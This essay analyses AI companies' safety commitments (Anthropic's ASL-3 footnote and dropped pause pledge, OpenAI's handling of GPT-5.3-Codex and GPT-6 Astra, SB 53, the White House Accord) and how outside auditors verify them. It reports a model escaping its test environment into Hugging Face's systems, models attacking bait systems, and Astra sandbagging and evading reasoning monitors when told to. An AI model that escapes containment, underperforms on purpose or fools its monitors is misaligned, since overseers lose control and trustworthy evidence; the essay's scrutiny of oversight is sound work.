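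| Who tries to steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gang outside the company | Covered | Covered |
| An employee without access to the systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| An employee with such access (a "sophisticated insider") | Covered | Not covered |
| An employee whom a foreign state has compromised | Covered unless "highly sophisticated" | Not covered |

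The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the day after the launch. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. He guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights without going through a locked-down interface, a group that might include a large share of the technical staff.

He also doubted that a company could stop counting its employees as a threat and still keep out criminals. Gangs commonly get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If 300 of a company's 1,000 staff can reach the weights and a gang steals one of their passwords, the company still has to protect the weights from the gang but no longer from the employee whose account the gang is using. It is hard to see how it could do one without the other.

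Anthropic argued that theft of the weights adds little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers, which was the danger that had led it to apply ASL-3. The argument is partly convincing, because somebody with a basic technical education is unlikely to have an accomplice among Anthropic's engineers. Greenblatt replied that others might steal the weights because they were valuable, and that the weights could then spread widely and reach amateurs.

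The company also argued that the risks from a model able to replace a junior researcher do not depend on theft. Greenblatt found this argument much weaker, because a thief could use such a model to speed up AI research at a hostile or less careful developer. Under Anthropic's March revision of the policy, ASL-3 security would also have to suffice for every model up to the next, much higher, research threshold.

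Greenblatt described what stronger security might involve when asked why a safety-minded company would resist it. A second, randomly chosen person might have to inspect all of a researcher's code and commands whenever the researcher did anything unusual with the weights, and the office and data centre might have no internet connection. Burdens like these could lead an honest company to decide that a standard was badly designed, but could also lead a company to abandon a good one.

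Greenblatt's most serious suspicion concerned the eight days. Under the policy, ASL-3 security had to be in place as soon as Anthropic found that it could not rule out the threshold. If it reached that finding before 14 May, and its security met only the looser version of the standard, it had been breaking its own rule until it changed the footnote. He listed ways in which it might have complied throughout:

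- It might have taken temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. It could also have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the rule changed.
- An extra security assessment, which the policy did not require, might have found a late problem, and the company might have covered it with stopgap measures.
- It might not have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 until after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped that this was wrong, because it would have left only eight days before the release, and putting off a decision until the bar had dropped would be especially bad.

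No outsider could tell which of these was true, if any. The footnote changed Anthropic's obligations, but its actual defences may have stayed the same, in which case nobody was less safe than before. Greenblatt thought a temporary shortfall for Opus 4 was not a big problem, rated other companies' policies worse, and gave Anthropic credit for publishing its changes and the reasons for them. But even if the defences were unchanged, the public had lost something, because Anthropic could now relax its defences against its own staff without breaking a promise.

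### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic faced a second complaint on the day it released Opus 4. In its first policy, in 2023, it had pledged to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely charged that the company had now reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which changed the safety levels to refer to sets of protections instead of kinds of model. Lovely had asked what a commitment meant if the company could retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, because the board of directors must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold itself accountable.

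An Anthropic employee went further online and called the charge false. The employee wrote that the policy specified two ASL-4 thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research, named AI R&D-4, and that the company had tested Opus 4 against both before releasing it. Lovely replied that Anthropic had promised more than thresholds. The 2023 text also committed it to define, before training any ASL-3 model, the tests that would warn of ASL-4. He added that AI R&D-4, despite its name, required only ASL-3 security, and that the threshold tied to ASL-4 was AI R&D-5. If an Anthropic employee could confuse these thresholds, other readers were likely to as well.

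| Part of ASL-4 | Promised in 2023? | Position when Opus 4 came out |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities that count | Yes | Described for weapons and for AI research |
| Warning tests, fixed in advance | Yes | Dropped in March 2025, though Anthropic did test Opus 4 |
| The protections required | Not in so many words | For weapons, left to "a future update"; for AI research, security against theft by states as a minimum |

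Lovely was right that Anthropic had not kept the promise, but he had less basis for calling the retreat quiet. After publication he amended the article to acknowledge that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the company's website, discussed the change. Anthropic had also run tests for ASL-4 and published the results, so it had not ignored that level.

The tests were worth promising in advance because a company that chooses them later already has a model it wants to sell. But tests written in 2023 might have been a poor fit for the models of 2025, as the placeholder tasks in the same policy were. Anthropic could have met both concerns by publishing new tests in, say, April 2025, while it was still developing Opus 4. Instead, it promised to reconsider its thresholds after each upgrade, when the new model would already exist.

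The last row of the table is important because it shows that Anthropic had described an ability that would make a model dangerous but not yet what it would do about such a model. OpenAI's framework had a similar gap until the summer of 2026, when the company had to fill it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and two readings of one table

Before that, OpenAI had a dispute over a standard it had already written. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, a High rating means the model could remove the obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks.

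*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity, to prevent them from deceiving their overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before it deployed one such model.

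OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and its internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

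The phrase does appear in OpenAI's framework, but its position is awkward for OpenAI. Each row of the framework's table describes a threshold, the harm that could follow and the safeguards required. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the description of harm, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to escape its controls could undermine every other protection. The list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment, to the High standard, for "large-scale internal deployment", without that condition.

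OpenAI can fairly argue that a safeguard has no purpose where the harm it is meant to prevent cannot arise, but the framework already covers that case. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI may make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. A model that cannot act alone would therefore satisfy the requirement, not be exempt from it. OpenAI would still have to set out the evidence and its limitations in a Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the remaining risk, for its Safety Advisory Group to assess.

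The evidence on autonomy was also open to dispute. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, less capable model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the rules were unclear.

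The critics have the better case on the text. That does not make the model dangerous, and OpenAI may have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex could do little harm on its own initiative. But after the time came to comply, OpenAI found a condition in its own rule that most readers would not have noticed.

### SB 53 makes the promise binding

Since January 2026, this has been a legal question as well as one of good faith. California's transparency act for AI developers, SB 53, requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they have done so. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident of its compliance.

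The law lets each company decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described its requirements as a low floor, under which a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, but may not violate it or lie about it. A company therefore takes much less legal risk by amending its framework before a release than by reinterpreting it afterwards. If OpenAI had moved the words about autonomy into the list of safeguards a week before the launch, the Midas Project would probably have had no legal complaint, although the model and its protections would have been the same. Such a law would tolerate a change like Anthropic's footnote of May 2025, added eight days before the release.

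Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask a court to decide what a broad phrase covers, which removes an advantage companies had in the older disputes. That could make companies more careful to keep their written commitments, but it could also lead them to choose wording that is harder to break. It would be easier to show that a company had broken a commitment to "require safeguards against misalignment" than to show that it had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which would take a very bad case.

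In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks as defined under California law and systemic risks as defined under EU law. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers only much larger harms, so one document could not easily serve both purposes. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that it included practices beyond what the law requires. It is uncertain whether a court would hold the company to those extra practices.

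### GPT-6 Astra and the order to halt

The Preparedness Framework requires a stronger response at Critical, the level above High. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has set a standard for the protections needed at that level. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had not set that standard, and none of its models had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

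The rule came into play in the summer of 2026, soon after an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using on its public products at the time, which had been switched off for the model, and concluded that they would have prevented the breach.

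Another model, Astra, then began to do very well in OpenAI's tests of cyber ability. This order of events comes from the company's own announcements.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let them resume case by case |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
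| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as committing the company to pause development at the Critical level, and reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI might be the first leading developer to slow one of its own models because of the model's cyber abilities.

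OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, however. In its 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused only activities that fell short of the new controls, and smaller-scale training continued under stricter conditions. The company could defend this in two ways. Until 1 September it had not ruled out a Critical rating for Astra but had not assigned one either, so the requirement to halt did not strictly apply. The work that continued also met the new controls, which OpenAI could treat as the standard the rule required it to specify.

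If that second defence is right, the order to halt ended almost as soon as it began, because OpenAI announced the new controls on the same day as the finding about Astra. A rule that appears to require a stop then works as a list of conditions for continuing, which the company writes when the rule is triggered. That may be sensible, since a total halt would also have stopped the training and testing that OpenAI used to check its safeguards. But a member of the public who read "halt further development" in 2025 would hardly have expected a model to go on sale 27 days after the first warning.

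OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays" to its research. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company was monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Software now checked the model's internal activity at each step and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff were expected to stop the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

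OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it watched. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which is an overstatement because the figure does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. It is still a large continuing expense that the 2025 framework did not specify, and a company interested only in appearances would have found something cheaper.

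### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI may release a Critical model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) declared that the safeguards met this standard and gave a good deal of evidence.

One test tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, somebody who tried ten different tricks would get past the model at least once 59 per cent of the time. That attacker would still have to get past the separate filters and the monitoring of suspicious accounts, and OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.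 Much therefore depends on these other layers, and the announcement gave fewer numbers about them.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave unprompted. For one test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the exposed systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol.

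The second result is less reassuring than the first because Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026), issued with the release. Much of the monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra was better able to control that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating things in it. When testers instructed it to underperform without being noticed, it succeeded, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without setting off the monitors. Fewer warnings might therefore mean that Astra committed fewer offences or that the monitors detected fewer of them. The bait test doesn't have this weakness because it counted the model's actions rather than relying on its written reasoning, although a model that suspected it was being tested might behave better than usual.

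OpenAI stressed that these failures occurred when it told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security rules. *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside commentary on the safety report, argued that several of the report's claims were unjustified and that some of the "better aligned" behaviour might be a warning sign.

No published standard can settle this disagreement. Under the framework, OpenAI identifies the ways harm could occur, picks a safeguard for each, chooses how to measure whether it works, and decides how effective it must be. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders then judge whether the safeguards together are sufficient. When OpenAI announced the framework in 2025, it promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiency meant in practice. The Safeguards Report is such a requirement, and it makes the company write down its reasoning.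 But the framework does not state how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, concluded that without a stated level of assurance the framework was "not much of a commitment" in effect, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models.

The Astra episode was more than paper compliance. OpenAI stopped work it wanted to do, paid for monitoring, restricted a product and published a finding against itself, and all of this probably made an accident less likely. But nobody outside the company can name a test result that would have led it to answer "not sufficient". Twenty-seven days may have been enough because the staff worked quickly and well, or because the company accepted whatever they had done by then.

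By early December 2026, OpenAI had not replaced the April 2025 version of its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that the promised rewrite was under way, but OpenAI rated and released Astra under the old version two weeks later. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for the evidence OpenAI thought companies should assemble before continuing a major training run, and the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described its safeguards from training to release.

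The company has a decent excuse for the delay, since rules that a company writes in a hurry after an accident may be poor ones, and over the summer it did more than its published rules required. But it can drop those extra measures without breaking the rules.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic once made a promise much like OpenAI's order to halt. As Axios summarised it, the company committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which it described as a comprehensive rewrite.

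Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a serious argument. If customers and researchers respond to one company's pause by moving to a rival with weaker protections, the pause may reduce risk very little, and the company that paused will have less influence afterwards.

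Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and anyone could have foreseen that some of them would not pause. A commitment to stop matters only when a company has a reason to continue, and competition is the most obvious reason. Anthropic could reply that it had hoped its example would lead other companies or governments to adopt similar rules, and that by 2026 too few had. That would make the change a response to new facts, but it would not fit the usual idea of an honest revision, because Anthropic would not have discovered that pausing was a bad way to limit the danger.

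Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise to pause and gave its reasons, so regulators who had been relying on the promise knew that they no longer could. This was not paper compliance, because Anthropic did not keep the word "pause" and reinterpret it, though doing so could have damaged its reputation less. In this respect, Anthropic left people better informed than a company that keeps a requirement to halt but waits until it applies to decide how much it must stop.

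In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The sentence was accurate but added no commitment, since a company can always stop making its product.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish risk reports, which assess the danger from all its deployed models together, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets detailed goals for its safety work. By early April the company had met two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Both are useful activities, but neither shows how much safer its models became. Anthropic seems to have seen this problem with the first goal, because it replaced it with more specific goals for the projects'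 progress.

OpenAI's experience over the summer is a small test of Anthropic's reasoning. OpenAI slowed part of its work for several weeks, at what it called great cost, and in early September still released what it described as its most capable model. A company can evidently survive a short, partial pause, but this is little evidence about a full stop lasting months, which the old promise might eventually have required.

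### When a rival's conduct relaxes the rules

Anthropic dropped a rule because of competition, but a company can also include an exception for competition in the rule itself. Anthropic's earlier policy had already allowed it to loosen its safeguards if other developers took worse precautions. OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

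The case for such a clause is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another company. Whether this is true depends on who gets past each company's defences. Suppose 100 people a year look for help with a cyberattack, and a careless rival's model helps 40 of them. The careful company's safeguards let through only 5. Citing the rival, the careful company relaxes its safeguards until they let through 30, still fewer than the rival's 40.

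| Attackers who get help from at least one company | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| If the most skilful attackers are the ones who succeed at both | 40 | 40 |
| If success at one company is unrelated to success at the other | 43 | 58 |

In the first case, everyone whom the relaxed safeguards let through could already have used the rival's model, so the change makes no difference. In the second, 60 people fail with the rival and then try the careful company, where 18 of them (30 per cent) now succeed, up from 3 (5 per cent). The careful company's safeguards remain much stronger than its rival's in both cases, so being "more protective than the other AI developer" does not by itself protect the public. The condition about overall risk would forbid the change in the second case, but the company would have to work out which case it was in by estimating a counterfactual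 that favours its own product.

One company's use of the clause could also allow another company to use it. Once the careful company lets through 30, a third developer that had let through 10 may cite it and move to 25. OpenAI wrote the condition about staying ahead "to avoid a race to the bottom", and it does slow one, since each company must remain a little better than the company it cites. But several companies could still end up much closer to the worst of them than they were at the start.

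Public acknowledgement is the most useful of the conditions because it lets outsiders check the estimate. But the framework has another route that does not explicitly require it. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have already crossed the threshold and what is publicly known of their safeguards. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's protections look sufficient without OpenAI lowering a formal requirement. An outsider who saw a model go on sale could not tell whether the group had judged its safeguards sufficient in themselves or sufficient given that another company had already released something worse.

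## Who checks the claim

Verification means confirming that a company has met the terms of its pledge. In September 2026, OpenAI's own advisers and leaders judged that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient. A company can ask an outside verifier to confirm such a judgement, but the reliability of that confirmation depends on who chose the verifier, who pays, and whether the verifier may question the pledge's definitions or only check that the company followed them.

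Who chooses and pays the verifier matters, because one who hopes for the company's business next year has a reason to be lenient. The definitions matter even when the verifier is honest and independent. Suppose the dye works has reclassified its vat rinse as "wash water" and hires an inspector to confirm that it discharges 50 tonnes of process waste. She arrives unannounced, takes her own samples and correctly certifies 50 tonnes, but the river still receives 100. Similarly, the FTC ran the cigarette smoking machines itself for about twenty years and had no reason to favor any brand, but its accurate figures misled smokers because they did not smoke the way the machine did.

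### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. It reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the regulator, so the audits did not stem from a voluntary pledge. The plants hired and paid the auditors. On paper the system was strict. Auditors had to visit in each of three seasons, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

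The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Factories could also shop around for an auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

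The researchers and the regulator took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to check a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
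- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Auditors who invented figures apparently chose ones that would pass without looking too good.

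The table gives approximate shares for all the pollutants together, worked out from the study's estimates.

| Share of readings | Old rules, auditor | Old rules, back-check | New rules, auditor | New rules, back-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of all readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they did not depend on the owner for their fee. Dishonest auditors were therefore not the only reason the old system failed.

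When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others on average. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The readings were concentrations, which a plant can lower by adding clean water, as the dye works did. But the volume of wastewater in Gujarat had not changed, so dilution does not explain the result.

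The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. This was probably because the regulator punished the worst polluters most often. It threatened closure or cut off electricity less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant emitted up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70 per cent of the time when a plant emitted over ten times the limit. Judged by its pass rate, the reform would have looked like a failure, although the rivers were cleaner.

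Duflo and her co-authors changed several things at once and could not separate their effects, though reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the fund began to pay for accuracy. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warned that the gains might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

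The bigger reason to doubt that the result applies to voluntary pledges is that Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory, while a company that fails an audit of its own promise usually faces no penalty that severe. Honest verification would probably change the company's conduct less than in Gujarat, unless customers, investors or a court acted on the findings.

### Auditors of forest projects

The same study lists carbon offsets among the markets where the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. This arrangement seems to have worked badly for forest credits. All 44 projects that Swinfield and colleagues reviewed had passed audits, which Verra requires before it issues credits, yet most had claimed far too much.

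That record doesn't prove that the auditors were corrupt or careless, because their main task was to confirm that a developer had applied an approved method correctly, and the approved methods allowed inflated baselines. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who invented readings, a forest auditor could reach a false conclusion even when every reading was correct.

Assigning forest auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would remove their reason to be lenient, but they would still be checking whether a forecast followed the rules. Verra's newer method goes further and has data providers with no stake in the credits estimate the expected forest loss. Swinfield and his co-authors call this kind of change critical but insufficient, so they also want certification to wait until the results are known.

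Credits are easier to audit when developers wait for results before claiming them. An auditor can't measure the clearing that a developer predicted in 2020 would happen by 2025. But if the developer waits until 2025 and claims credits by comparing its forest with similar forests, a second team can repeat the comparison with the same satellite images, much as the engineering colleges repeated the chimney readings.

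The repeat estimate would be much less exact. Even research teams have agreed only loosely about individual projects, so a fund that docked an auditor's pay for every mismatch would punish honest work. The fund could still look for a pattern across an auditor's projects. If an auditor approved claims from 20 projects, random errors would make some too high and others too low, and the total would be roughly right. If the total is four times the later estimates, while other auditors' totals are close to the later estimates for their clients, the auditor is probably lenient, even though nobody can be sure about any single forest.

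### Outside reviewers at AI companies

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over who checks its risk reports. The Trust can now request an external review of a report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, so it can turn down one who is too friendly to the company. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. This arrangement is weaker protection than choosing reviewers at random, because Anthropic created the Trust, but it is better than letting the people who wrote the report hire its reviewer.

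By October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun to receive access like that of employees and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

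METR publicly faulted Anthropic's case on Claude Opus 4.6 and later questioned the company's finding on the July models. METR can therefore publish objections to how Anthropic applies a definition, but Anthropic still writes the definition.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. Accenture is a large consultancy with many corporate clients, so anyone applying the condition on other business would need to know what else it does for Anthropic.

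These conditions leave the choice of evaluator to the company. They also remove a reward for flattering results without adding one for accuracy. Gujarat's fund could pay auditors for accuracy only because someone repeated a sample of their work. AI evaluators could do something similar by having two teams test the same model separately. The letter asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them explain where they disagree, which is a step in that direction.

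An evaluator may also be biased towards alarm. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. These ties are a fair reason to want evaluators from different backgrounds, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

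Government testers don't depend on a company for their pay, and they can in principle use their own definition of a dangerous capability instead of the company's. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to review a framework that lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. But each company decides whether to submit its model, and the framework provides for confidentiality and includes a classified threshold. If a model did badly, the company could still release it, and the public might never learn the result.

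### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised the two-page text, companies should do four things:

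- They should run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work.
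- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

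| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

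Each company must therefore hire its auditor up to a month before it has the standards. Those standards will be internal, so the auditor will mostly check whether a company's controls meet requirements the company set for itself. If one company requires its staff to investigate a serious alarm about a model within 30 minutes and another allows a week, both could pass, and their reports would show the same result.

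The order of the deadlines may be useful, because an auditor that arrives in December can criticise a weak standard before the company adopts it in January. But an auditor that helps to write a standard will later judge its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a similar worry about evaluators who helped to design the controls they review. She adds that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Readers could also mistake the findings of a narrow assessment for a general endorsement.

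Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so strict rules would probably be good for its business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones, and its writer, an auditor, would probably benefit too. Still, evidence from Gujarat supports them both, because the going price for an audit there was lower than the cost of doing one honestly.

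The companies have set no deadline for the audits, and none of the five commitments is to publish the findings. Krywko reported in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the field has not settled what a rigorous AI audit involves, so the auditors have no agreed outside standard to use. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. After an accident, a company could show a regulator or a court a clean certificate even if the auditor had examined very little.

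The gaps may close, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. California's SB 53 could also give those standards some legal force, because a company that wrote them into its published safety framework would then have to follow them.

Another possibility is a shared body to test models before release. Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. If the new body assigned evaluators to companies and paid the evaluators from a common fund, it would copy the main features of the Gujarat reform. But if the companies also controlled its rules, they would share an interest in keeping those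 rules easy to meet.

### Can outsiders judge AI safeguards?

Engineers who build a model know far more about it than a visiting auditor does. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Such experts are scarce, and AI companies can usually pay them more than auditors can.

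This objection is serious for some kinds of audit and weak for others. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, which anyone with access to the records could have discovered. The dispute over its ASL-3 security standard depends largely on when the company decided it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold, and what protections it had in place that day. A competent auditor with dated documents and permission to interview staff could probably settle much of that dispute without being able to train a model.

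Judging whether the remaining risk is small enough takes specialists, but they don't have to work for the company. METR, a non-profit, was able to identify weaknesses in a company's argument once it had read the unredacted risk report. Outsiders lack access partly because companies choose not to give it, so a company that keeps auditors out cannot fairly argue that they know too little to audit it.

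Chiodo, though, expects auditors who have a desk and a badge, and who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, to find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating auditors regularly would help, but a new team needs time to learn how the company works. Where auditors need that time, Duflo and her co-authors suggest assignments of more than a year. An outside body could still decide which auditors go to which company.

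Companies also want to withhold some of what auditors learn. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators in September, he reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, though not to remove a finding because it was unfavourable. A report that explained how to get past a model's weapons filters would do harm, so Chiodo goes too far in thinking that this reservation defeats the purpose. Edwards makes the better point that decisions about what to redact will be political and commercial. An evaluator who has seen the full text could at least state publicly whether the redacted parts would change a reader's conclusion.

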